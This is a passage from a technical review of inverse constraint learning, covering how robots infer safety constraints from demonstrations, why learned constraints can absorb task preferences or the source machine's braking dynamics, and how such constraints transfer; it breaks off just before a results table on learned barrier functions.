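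This leads to their main limit on what can be learned. To prove a state unsafe, the learner must know that all the other states on the route are safe, including those just before and after it. If no step is longer than Δx, the state must lie within Δx of safe ground. The learner can therefore prove at most an outer shell of the forbidden region unsafe, with thickness Δx. For a robot that moves up to 10 centimetres per step, this is the outer 10 centimetres, and for continuous motion the shell shrinks to the boundary. A 10-centimetre shell may be enough to stop that robot, but a robot with longer steps could jump over it.

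The learner may not be able to identify even the outer shell of an unsafe region. When the aim is a short path, the learner can't prove that anything is unsafe from a straight demonstration, because no shorter path exists. A drive through town at 30 is similarly uninformative when no alternative has a higher reward. Chou and colleagues also found that the learner could not prove that the parts of a region along its long straight edges were unsafe, because no shorter path enters the region there at only one point.

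They illustrate the remaining ambiguity on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. The number still possible falls as follows:

| Demonstrations | Using safe routes only | Also using shorter, unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in whether one cell, another cell, or both are unsafe. No start and goal on this grid produce a shorter route through just one of these cells, so more shortest-path demonstrations cannot distinguish the three sets. Forbidding both cells may create a spurious hazard, but forbidding only one may miss a danger.

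Only a visit can prove that a cell is safe. If a route scores better on the task but the demonstrator did not take it, that can prove that an unvisited cell is unsafe. Finding more such routes therefore never rules out a ban on every unvisited cell.

Extra assumptions can fill the gaps. On a larger U-shaped region, Chou and colleagues recovered the exact shape by preferring solutions in which neighbouring cells have the same label. In another test, a single safe drive through hills was enough to recover the exact slope at which a robot would slip, because the method started from the correct assumption that only slope mattered. The guarantee does not cover such assumptions, and it has its own conditions. In a test with a simulated car, the method checked routes only at intervals and wrongly marked some harmless cells as guaranteed unsafe. The guarantee also depends on near-optimal experts.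 If a human's route may be 10% worse than the best one, a slightly better route that the human didn't take could still be safe.

### How exactly a reward must be known

The same difficulty arises when the unknown is the reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that even exact knowledge of an expert's policy does not single out one reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) ask how accurately a learner must recover the reward for it to work in a new task. The learner in their setting lacks only the reward and knows the dynamics, the safety costs and their limits, and the expert's full occupancy measure.

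Their first theorem describes every reward that makes the expert optimal. For an expert with an entropy bonus, the fitting rewards are

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π_E(a | s) + [ η(s) − γ E η(s′) ] + Σ wᵢ cᵢ(s, a), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is a reward that would explain the expert's policy π_E if there were no constraints, and β again describes how closely the expert follows the best choice. The term in brackets, known as potential shaping, adds η(s) to the reward for being in a state and subtracts the discounted expected value of η at the next state. Over a whole run these amounts cancel except for a quantity fixed by the starting state, so they don't affect behaviour. The last sum covers only the active constraints. Increasing the reward for actions that count toward a constraint's limit doesn't change behaviour when the limit already prevents the agent from taking them more often.

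Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions and β = 1. The second action earns 2 more than the first, but a safety limit allows it at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, the expert would choose it 88% of the time. With the limit, the expert chooses it 75% of the time, and any reward difference of 1.10 or more would produce the same behaviour. If the target task has no such limit, a learner that inferred a difference of 1.10 still chooses the second action 75% of the time, whereas one that inferred a difference of 5 chooses it 99% of the time.

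The second theorem covers transfer to tasks with the same costs but any limits on them, and with any dynamics within a fixed distance of the source dynamics, however small that distance is. The rewards that fit the demonstrations all lead to the same optimal behaviour across these tasks if and only if each equals the expert's reward plus a constant. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, that the expert is optimal for some reward the learner considers, and that a bonus such as entropy makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action some probability.

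One direction of the proof is immediate, because adding a constant changes every policy's total by the same amount. For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour raise the limits until no constraint is active. The cost terms then disappear, so a reward that fits the demonstrations and transfers can differ from the true one only by potential shaping. But shaping depends on where each action leads, so shaping terms that cancel under one set of dynamics generally do not cancel under another. A reward therefore transfers safely only if its difference from the true reward counts as shaping under all the nearby dynamics.

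They then construct two artificial sets of dynamics. In one, the first action leaves the agent where it is and the second moves it to the next state in a row. The other swaps the effects of the two actions. Only a constant counts as shaping in both. They then blend a little of each into dynamics close to those of the source task. The argument still works if a certain polynomial in the size of the blend is nonzero. This polynomial is nonzero for a full blend, so it can be zero at only finitely many sizes, and the argument also works for arbitrarily small blends.

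If the learner considers every possible reward and there is more than one state, the condition always fails, because shaping has one free value for each state. A restricted class of rewards can satisfy it. The learner recovers the reward exactly if no nonzero reward in the class can be built from shaping and the safety costs.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with rewards in two cells and limits on the time spent in two rectangular areas. One class of rewards covered only the 20 boundary cells and satisfied the condition for exact recovery. The other covered all 36 cells and did not. They also tried learners that ignored the safety limits. The table gives the loss compared with the best policy under the true reward:

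| Learner | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, boundary rewards | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |
| Knows the limits, rewards in any cell | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, boundary rewards | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards in any cell | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The more flexible of the two learners that ignored the limits did better in the source task but worse in the target task. It could imitate the effect of the limits by lowering rewards in the restricted areas, and those low rewards remained after the limits were removed.

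The test supports only part of the theorem, since it changed the limits but not the dynamics. The loss of 0.0017 also comes from a single fitting reward, while the theorem concerns all of them. When the condition fails, some fitting reward goes wrong in some nearby task, but the algorithm may happen to choose one that does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a graded measure, the largest loss that the recovered reward causes across a set of possible dynamics.

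More data did not identify the true reward. In a second test, the constrained learner's policy grew closer to the expert's as the number of demonstrated runs rose from 10 to 10,000, but how close its reward came to the true one depended heavily on how the researchers bounded the size of the rewards. A follow-up, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proves that demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

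### From rewards to constraints

These theorems treat the constraints as known, so they do not directly describe a learner that knows the reward and has to find the constraint. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, with an entropy bonus, a constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is r − λc. If r is known, the expert's behaviour provides information about the product λc. When the constraint is inactive, λ is zero, so the product is zero whatever the cost function c is.

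If the learner carries the product into the target task as a fixed penalty, the transfer theorem applies, and the penalty must be right up to a constant. Different errors matter for a hard constraint. On the motorway, the costs v − 30 and v − 50 differ by a constant, and as penalties with a weight of 40, both make the agent drive at 50. As hard constraints that must not exceed zero, they make it drive at 30 and 50 respectively. Doubling a cost changes the penalty but not the hard constraint. A hard constraint is less demanding in one respect, since the learner needs to know only which actions are forbidden, not how bad they are, but the learner in the van example does not meet even this requirement.

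Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, directly study the transfer of learned costs. For hard constraints, they prove that a learned cost keeps the agent away from an action in the target task if that action earns more than the expert's choice in both tasks. In the van example, no speed earns more than 30 does in town, so the guarantee doesn't cover any speed.

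In the experiments on four small grids, policies trained with the transferred costs violated no constraints and achieved expert-level reward. The target tasks had more random movement and a larger reward, but still gave that reward only at the goal. The agent therefore had little reason to visit places that the source task had left untested.

Yue and colleagues also bound the loss of reward when the true constraint is the same in both tasks. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and the difference in dynamics. It assumes that every safe state gets some minimum share of visits, and that the learned cost already works well with the target task's reward under the source dynamics. An agent that learned no speed limit in town fails the second condition, because it prefers 70 to the safe speed of 50 under the motorway's reward.

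## Task preferences mistaken for safety constraints

In the van example, the agent knew exactly what the drivers were trading off. Suppose it knew only that faster driving saves time, and took the reward in town to be 60v instead of 60v − v². Each extra mile per hour would then seem to earn 60 more units, so only a speed limit could explain why the drivers stayed at 30. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions would give a multiplier of 60 and put the limit at exactly 30. Under the correct reward, 30 is the best speed in town even without a limit, so the town drives rule out only limits below 30. An agent that inferred the false limit would drive at 30 on the motorway and lose 1,200 units.

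Most inverse constraint learning methods need someone to specify the task reward. Anwar and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the main task is often easy to encode, which leaves only the constraints to learn from demonstrations. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider it often unrealistic to assume the reward is known, and their method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* works without it. Drivers who obey the same traffic rules, for example, still differ in their routes and driving styles, and these preferences are usually unknown to the learner.

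### How a preference becomes a prohibition

Suppose two safe routes lead from the sink to the plate cupboard in the old kitchen. The short one takes 6 steps, and the long one, past the window, takes 10. The person values the view as much as saving 8 steps, so their true reward is −6 for the short route and −2 for the long one. The robot's designer knows only that steps take time, so specifies rewards of −6 and −10. The robot then watches the person make ten trips, all past the window.

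Under the noisily optimal model with β = 1, the two rewards lead to very different conclusions:

| Reward the robot assumes | Chance of the window route without a constraint | Gain in log-likelihood from forbidding the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 0.018 | 40.2 |
| Steps and the view | 0.982 | 0.18 |

With the full reward, forbidding the short route gains 0.018 per trip, well below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry mostly used, so the route stays open. With a reward that counts only steps, forbidding the route gains 4.02 per trip, about three times the evidence against route A in the earlier three-route example, where the constraint was real.

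A penalty large enough to keep the short route open would also cause real hazards to be missed. More demonstrations make the mistake worse. A hundred trips past the window would raise the gain to 402.

Under Yue and colleagues' rule for hard constraints, a learned cost must cover any action that would have earned more than the expert's behaviour. The short route would have earned 4 more under the designer's reward, but 4 less under the person's reward.

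The robot gains nothing from the view, but in later tasks it still walks four unnecessary steps on every trip, and a ladder left by the window stops it from reaching the cupboard at all. A preference for smooth movement has the same effect. If a person carries pans slowly because they prefer to, and the written reward counts only time, the robot infers a speed limit and keeps to it even when it has to hurry.

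A designer can also mistake a safety constraint for a preference. Suppose the person avoids the short route only because it has a rotten floorboard. If the designer wrongly believes that the person loves the view and adds 8 units for it, the view fully explains the trips past the window, so the robot infers no constraint and misses the danger.

### Constraint inference as reward inference

A result by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain why demonstrations alone can't separate a preference from a prohibition. The constraint game of Kim and colleagues involves three nested choices: a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy. The policy depends only on the product λc. If the candidate cost functions include every positive multiple of each member, then λc is itself a candidate, and the learner can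 fix λ at 1 without losing anything. The problem shrinks to

max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, with the known reward r held fixed and only −c left to learn. Hugessen and colleagues show that when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with no limits on the weights, any solution of the ordinary reward-inference problem also solves the constraint problem, under a technical condition on the set of policies. The learner can infer the expert's total reward and subtract it from the known reward to get the cost.

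Now let the expert have a preference p that is missing from r. An expert with an entropy bonus behaves as if the reward were r + p − λc, so the subtraction gives

known reward − inferred total reward = λc − p.

A learner can infer this difference from the demonstrations, but not its two parts. In the kitchen λc is zero, so the remainder is a cost of −8 on the window route, which is a bonus. But Hugessen and colleagues keep the learned cost positive, or nearly so, because they want the constraint only to discourage actions. A learner with that restriction can't give the window route that bonus, but it can put a cost of 8 on the short route, which produces exactly the same choice probabilities. It then treats a preference for the window route as a prohibition on the short one.

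In experiments on five simulated robots, most of which had limits on position, the simplified method did better on average than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. It earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics, and had significantly fewer episodes with a violation on three of the four. The two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that the simpler approach is always better.

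They also argue, without testing it, that the simplification loses nothing in transfer, because the learned cost differs from the older methods' cost only by a scale factor, which a new multiplier can correct in the target task. That multiplier can fix the scale, but it rescales λc − p as a whole, so the preference stays in the learned cost.

A later experiment, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applied the method to a small driving robot. The known reward was for speed, and the robot had to learn to stay in the right-hand lane. On a large simulated loop, the robot spent nearly twice as long in the lane with the learned cost as with the speed reward alone. A physical robot using a model trained on a smaller loop made a few successful turns. The expert was a controller that steers towards points on the centre line of the lane, so the learned cost may penalise the edges of the lane as well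 as the wrong side of the road. This would do little harm on an empty loop, but it could keep the robot from edging round a parked car.

### Dividing the reward by features

If demonstrations determine only the total reward, separating the task reward from the constraints requires other information. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) uses a list of features for this. With its method, transferable constraint learning, the designer doesn't need to specify the task reward, only the features it may depend on, such as the distance to the goal.

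The method infers a total reward r from the demonstrations. Using only the chosen features, it then looks for the task reward r_p whose policy is closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the policy for r. This r_p explains as much of the behaviour as those features permit, and the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, becomes the constraint, with −r_c as its cost. In the target task, the designer supplies a new task reward, and the agent must keep the cost at each step below its highest value in the demonstrations.

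Jang and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations in each:

| Task | Constraint on the expert | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an object on a tray | The object tilts by at most 15° | New objects, new start and goal positions |
| Follow a wall to a goal | Distance to the wall between 0.10 and 0.15 | 100 randomly curved walls |
| Wipe a surface | Contact force of at least 0.8 | 100 randomly curved surfaces |

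Transferable constraint learning had the lowest violation rate of six methods in all the new environments. In 6,000 versions of the tray task, its success rate reached 89.1%. With new objects, it outperformed the next best method, that of Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. Three of the comparison methods, including that one, performed similarly to one another when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues suspect that the constraints these methods learned still contained parts of the original task.

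They checked this suspicion in a simpler task, where an agent had to reach a point on a plane. In 100 random environments, they measured the correlation between the true task reward and the reward each method assigned to the constraint. The correlation was near zero for transferable constraint learning and much higher for the other methods. This is the most direct evidence in the study because it measures how much the learned constraint reflects the task.

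The researchers then used a Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. For the tray task, they spent six hours training an expert policy, collected 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and trained the learner on the real arm for two hours. The arm then carried both the bar and an unfamiliar T-shaped object without tilting either very far. For wall-following, simulated demonstrations kept the tool between 9 and 11 centimetres from the wall. The real arm then moved a ball along a new 3D-printed wall without dropping it. Jang and colleagues describe these runs as successful but give no success rates.

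None of these experts had a preference outside the task features. The simulated experts wanted to reach the goal and obeyed one constraint, and the new tasks also consisted of reaching a goal. If distance were the only feature in the kitchen, the person's liking for the window would end up in the remainder, and the robot would treat it as a constraint. Adding the window to the feature list would fix that, but a longer list could let the task reward absorb a real safety constraint. In the simulated tray task, the features were the positions of the tray and the goal. If the expert had avoided one end of the track because of a drop, a reward based on tray position could have accounted for that avoidance, and the designer would then have discarded it along with the old task reward. The method therefore requires someone to know beforehand which features belong to the task and which to safety.

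### Demonstrators who want different things

Other people's behaviour can supply some of this knowledge. If one walker keeps to the grass and another crosses the rocks, then the rocks can't be forbidden. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, with a method called MOCI. It takes a mixed set of unlabelled demonstrations and assumes that they come from a fixed number of expert types, which have different preferences but share the same hard constraints.

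MOCI alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type. It then updates each type's reward weights and looks for shared constraints among the states nobody visited, using much the same greedy search and stopping threshold as Scobee and Sastry.

In the tests, ten demonstrations came from a "grass-lover" and ten from a "rock-lover", and water was forbidden to both. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI inferred the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell in 25. The error was 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

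Shah and colleagues' ablation suggests that separating the two types contributes little to the large gap between MOCI and the maximum-likelihood method. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, a version that fitted a single preference to everybody had an average error of 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, and the standard deviation was above 0.03 in both cases. A more likely reason for the gap is that MOCI learns the reward weights, whereas the maximum-likelihood method takes a reward as given, and no single given reward describes both walkers. The comparison does not isolate this effect, though.

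MOCI still mistakes some preferences for safety constraints, the error it is meant to prevent. On a 6-by-6 grid, it correctly forbade the water but also forbade several harmless tiles that neither walker had visited. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will forbid tiles that the experts merely disliked. Differences in preference help only where they lead people to different places, and tiles that everyone dislikes go unvisited. MOCI also gave water a negative weight in both walkers' rewards, so it recorded the same avoidance as both a dislike and a prohibition. The study did not transfer the constraints to a new task, where recording the avoidance twice would start to matter.

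### Good behaviour without the true constraint

Kim and colleagues call recovering the true constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems, because it requires strong assumptions, and they aim for good behaviour instead. This is reasonable within the source task, where a robot that always walks past the window fetches the plates as safely and quickly as the person did.

After transfer, the same remainder can be harmless or harmful, depending on how the agent uses it. Suppose the robot has to fetch a fire extinguisher from beside the cupboard, and each step now costs 5 units. If the robot treats the learned cost of 8 as a fixed penalty, the short route scores −38 and the long one −50, so it takes the short route. If it treats the cost as a hard constraint, it takes the long route and arrives four steps later.

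A hard constraint is the better choice for a real hazard because a larger reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, as Yue and colleagues found on four grids and Lindner and colleagues found in simulated driving. But a hard constraint also makes a task preference absolute if the preference was mistaken for a safety constraint. To choose between a penalty and a hard constraint, the designer has to know whether the remainder is a preference or a prohibition, and can't tell which from good behaviour in the source task.

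Even with a correct list of the expert's preferences, an inferred reward may not transfer to a task with a different discount factor γ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for many models of how experts behave, even a slight change in γ can spoil the transfer, as can a change in the dynamics. Potential shaping cancels over a run only for the γ it was built with, so two rewards that fit the expert equally well at one value of γ can rank policies very differently at another. A remainder taken from such a reward may therefore work in the source task but fail in a target task that differs only in requiring the agent to look further ahead.

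Considering only a narrower class of rewards can remove this ambiguity, such as rewards given only for a single transition like arriving at the cupboard. But the true reward has to belong to that class, and it does not if the person wants the plates and also enjoys the view.

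## Constraints that depend on the source system's dynamics

Even if a learned constraint contains none of the expert's preferences, it may depend on how well the expert's machine could steer or stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a fallen tree, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so this car needs 100 / 4 = 25 metres. A safe driver is never closer to the tree than that at 10 metres per second, and an agent that learns from the driver forbids being any closer at that speed. The agent then applies the rule in a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and needs only 6.25 metres to stop from the same speed. The rule now forbids 18.75 metres of road that this car could safely use.

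The better car can still enter that stretch if it slows down first. Ten metres from the tree, the rule limits it to 6.3 metres per second, although it could stop in time from 12.6.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which here means that the car has hit the tree. It is the same for both cars. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set. If x is the distance to the tree, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking, the tube consists of the failure set and every state with

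x < v² / (2b).

The tube therefore depends on the brakes as well as the tree.

The general definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. A state s belongs to the tube of a failure set F if, for every way of controlling the system, some disturbance would push it from s into F. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute the tube, treats this as a game in which the controller acts to keep the system as far from F as possible and the disturbance acts to bring it closer. The resulting value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have, and the tube is where V(s) is negative. Without wind, a car 20 metres from the tree at 10 metres per second has a value of −5 with the weak brakes and 13.75 with the strong ones. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

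### Why demonstrations cannot separate the two sets

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) compares two experts with the same dynamics and goal, one who must never enter the failure set and one who must never enter its backward reachable tube. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube includes it, and a policy that avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because from there it would end up in the failure set. The two rules therefore allow the same policies, and the same ones are best. For example, "don't hit the tree" and "never be closer than your stopping distance" produce identical driving, so an observer can't tell from any number of drives which rule the driver had in mind.

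This argument holds only if failure is certain once the system is in the tube. That is true if there is no disturbance, or if the disturbance is always the worst possible. In ordinary gusty wind, an expert might pass through part of the tube without failing.

The demonstrations fit both sets, so the choice depends on the algorithm. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the constraint game returns the tube after a single round. The learner begins with no constraint, and its entropy bonus occasionally takes it to every state. The best possible classifier for telling its states from the expert's is

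ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the cost is infinite. Everywhere else both frequencies are positive and the cost is finite. The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube.

The proof assumes exact optimisation, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function of the state. It also assumes that the expert is optimal with an entropy bonus, and therefore visits every safe state occasionally. This last assumption is the most demanding. If the learner spends 1% of its time in a safe state and the expert 0.01%, the cost there should be log 100, or about 4.6. But if the state does not appear in the recorded demonstrations, it is indistinguishable from part of the tube. A revised version of the paper relaxes the assumption by pooling several tasks with the same dynamics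 and constraint, which only have to cover the safe states collectively.

The theorem assumes full coverage, which excludes spurious hazards that come from places the expert had no reason to visit. A constraint can therefore be wrong for a new machine even when the demonstrations cover everything that was safe for the old one.

The result also depends on how the algorithm chooses among constraints that fit. Forbidding the failure set already rules out every run through the tube, so a method that selects the smallest sufficient constraint need not add the rest of the tube. This follows from the equivalence of the two rules, but Qadri and colleagues did not test it. Such a method might forbid a few states inside the tube instead of the failure set, if every run to the tree has to pass through them.

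### An experiment with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a variant of the Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle whose state is its position and heading. The car had to reach various goals without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. It moved forwards at 0.6 by default, and the controller could change this speed and turn the car. Both controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the non-agile version. A disturbance could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis.

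The tubes differ because only the agile car can back away faster than the disturbance can push it. Its full reverse speed is 0.9, slightly above the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is facing the obstacle at close range, a push from behind will drive it into the obstacle before it can turn round.

The researchers trained expert policies with access to the obstacle's location, and collected demonstrations from each car. The first version of the paper used about 150 start and goal positions, and the revised version about 200. They then inferred a constraint for each car with the multi-task algorithm of Kim and colleagues. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

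The non-agile car had the larger tube and the larger inferred constraint. On maps of the state space, each car's constraint resembled its tube, but imperfectly. Qadri and colleagues attribute the mismatch to gaps in the demonstrations. They had to limit the number of tasks because the algorithm trains a separate reinforcement learning policy for each one.

They also scored the constraints as classifiers on accuracy, recall, precision (the share of states marked unsafe that are unsafe) and F1, which combines precision and recall. The revised version averages these scores over three random seeds. But the paper labels the scores as a comparison with the true failure set, while using them to argue that the constraint matches the tube. If a tube were twice the size of the failure set, a constraint that matched the tube perfectly would have only 50% precision against the failure set. I therefore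 find the maps more convincing than the scores, though a visual resemblance in one system with three state variables is modest evidence.

Earlier studies may have overlooked the problem because, as Qadri and colleagues note, the field often uses agile systems. If a robot can stop or turn almost at once, as the agile car can, its tube is nearly the same as the failure set, so the learned constraint appears to show where the hazard is.

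### Moving the constraint to a more or less agile system

In the first version of the paper, Qadri and colleagues warned that a constraint learned from the agile car would probably let the non-agile car enter unsafe regions and hit the obstacle. The revised version replaces that warning with an analysis of a target system that plans its whole run under its own dynamics and must never enter the source tube. Such a system must also avoid any state from which it could not avoid entering the tube later, so it adds its own safety margin to the learned constraint.

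| Source system | Target system | Effect according to the revised analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Able to stop or turn at once | Less agile | No over-conservatism |
| Non-agile | More agile | Over-conservatism |
| Moderately agile | Non-agile | Over-conservatism |

In the first case, the source tube is the failure set. A target system that plans to avoid the failure set automatically stays out of its own tube, so it behaves as if it had learned the constraint from a system with the same dynamics. The second case is the car with strong brakes and the 25-metre rule.

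In the third case, the source tube is smaller than the target's own. The analysis shows that the target avoids a set at least as large as its own tube, but the two can be equal. Suppose the car with weak brakes uses the rule learned from the car with strong ones, x ≥ v² / 16. If it brakes fully from 25 metres, it has 6.25 metres left when it slows to 5 metres per second, and the rule requires only 1.6. It satisfies the rule all the way to a stop, so the rule adds no unnecessary caution.

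The loss appears if the agent learned a fixed distance instead of one that shrinks as the car slows. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 6.25 metres from the tree. The car with weak brakes then has to start braking 31.25 metres from the tree instead of 25. The constraint already included a stopping distance, and the car has added its own.

The analysis also assumes that at least one policy can satisfy the transferred constraint. A car with strong brakes that starts 15 metres from the tree at 10 metres per second could stop with 8.75 metres to spare, but it already violates the 25-metre rule when it starts, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. Qadri and colleagues argue for these transfer cases from the definitions and report no runs with a transferred constraint.

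### A small tube as a late alarm

Some systems use their constraint as an alarm instead of planning ahead with it. They drive normally until they reach a forbidden state, and only then brake. An alarm based on a smaller tube comes too late for a less agile system. This follows from the definitions and is not a result from the paper.

When the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the rule learned with strong brakes sounds the alarm 6.25 metres from the tree. The car with weak brakes needs 25 metres to stop. It brakes as hard as it can and hits the tree two-thirds of a second later, still moving at 8.7 metres per second. Starting more slowly doesn't prevent the crash, because the alarm distance shrinks in proportion to the stopping distance. The car always hits the tree at 87% of its initial speed.

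The same constraint can therefore be harmless when a car plans with it but useless as a warning when the car doesn't. Planners that look only a short way ahead fall between these cases. The weak brakes take five seconds to stop the car from 10 metres per second. A planner that looks two seconds ahead would accept that speed 18.25 metres from the tree, because two seconds of full braking would bring the car to 2.25 metres from the tree at 6 metres per second, just outside the forbidden region. The car would then need another 9 metres to stop, but the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to detect this while a collision can still be avoided.

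The first version's warning about agents while they are exploring still applies, because the revised analysis describes the best policy under the constraint. An agent learning by trial may have to crash several times before it finds that policy. A tube that suits the target system would steer it away from crashes much earlier, which is why Qadri and colleagues also consider learning a tube useful when the dynamics stay the same.

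### Removing the source dynamics

If the agent could recover the failure set itself, it could compute the right tube for any new machine whose dynamics it knew. In an untested proposal, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint rules out. Every tube contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes does too.

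In the braking example, the intersection is the smallest tube. At 10 metres per second, cars that brake at 2, 5 and 8 m/s² have tubes of 25, 10 and 6.25 metres, so the first two don't make the intersection any smaller. To shrink it to one metre, the agent would need demonstrations from a car that brakes at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. More variety would help if the machines had different strengths. If one vehicle could stop quickly and another could turn sharply, their tubes would overlap only in states where neither ability is enough.

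Errors in the learned constraints are a further problem, because the intersection marks a dangerous state as safe if any one of them does. If each constraint independently had a 5% chance of missing a given danger, an intersection of four would have about a 19% chance of missing it. Spurious hazards become rarer for the same reason, so the method reduces over-conservatism but misses more dangers.

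They also suggest learning the constraint on features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the target system can match as well as the expert did. The hill-driving test by Chou and colleagues illustrates the first condition. A map of slopes is the same for every robot, but the slope at which a robot slips depends on the robot, so one with better tyres might not slip at the limit the method learned.

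For braking, a more portable feature would be the car's stopping distance divided by its distance to the tree. Keeping this ratio at or below one requires at least 25 metres with the weak brakes and 6.25 metres with the strong ones. The feature works because the designer has built the car's dynamics into it, so somebody has to measure the new car's brakes before the agent can use the rule.

### Allowing for mismatched dynamics during inference

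The dynamics can also be wrong even if no one deliberately changed the machine. For example, an agent may learn in a simulator whose brakes are better than the real ones. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method, AR-ICRL, represents the mismatch as an opponent that interferes with the agent's movements while the agent learns to earn reward safely. The algorithm then adjusts the constraint so that the resulting policy matches the expert's demonstrations.

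For example, suppose the expert drives a car with weak brakes while the learner's simulator has strong ones. Without an opponent, stopping 25 metres from the tree is unnecessary in the simulator, so the learner has to attribute the whole distance to a constraint. If an opponent can weaken the simulated brakes, a policy that avoids the tree will keep its distance even without a constraint, so the learner needs to attribute less of the distance to one.

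Experiments in discrete and continuous environments support the method, but its protection should depend on how much interference the designer allows. If the opponent can reduce braking from 8 to 4 m/s², the agent prepares for a stopping distance of 12.5 metres, which is too short for the weak brakes. If the opponent can reduce braking to 2 m/s², the agent is prepared for the weak brakes, but a car with good brakes must also start braking 25 metres away. The opponent also can't represent hazards missing from the world model.

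Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) had a similar idea in earlier work on learning rewards. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* proves a limit on how much worse the learner can do when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The limit depends on the ℓ₁ distance between the two sets of transition probabilities, which is the sum of their absolute differences. If braking succeeds with probability 0.9 for the expert and 0.6 for the learner, and the car skids otherwise, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The paper's robust algorithm performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics differed.

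By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that none of the standard models of expert behaviour is robust to wrong assumptions about the dynamics. The two results are compatible, since a learner can lose the guarantee that it will recover an equivalent reward and still perform only slightly worse. For a hard safety constraint, though, a bound on lost reward gives little assurance, because a policy that loses little reward on average can still crash.

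### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

If the target machine is the same as the source machine, a constraint that depends on its dynamics is just what a safety filter needs. Such a filter leaves a controller alone until its next action would threaten safety, then changes the action as little as possible. One common kind uses a control barrier function B, which is zero or positive in the safe region, and requires

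dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of B may fall quickly when it is large, but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

For the car with strong brakes, a suitable function is B = x − v² / 16, the distance that would remain to the tree if the car braked fully to a stop. If α(B) equals B per second, a car travelling at 10 m/s doesn't have to brake until it is 16.25 metres from the tree. At the same speed, the filter requires braking of 4 m/s² at 11.25 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 6.25 metres.

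*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the result of Qadri and colleagues to train such a function without a specified failure set. The method needs expert demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that can do the task but may be unsafe. It infers a constraint by comparing the expert's runs with filtered runs of the reference controller. It then uses the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network B on the labelled states.

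The table gives collision and success rates in four simulated tasks. For comparison, the last two columns show results for a barrier function trained with the true safety labels.

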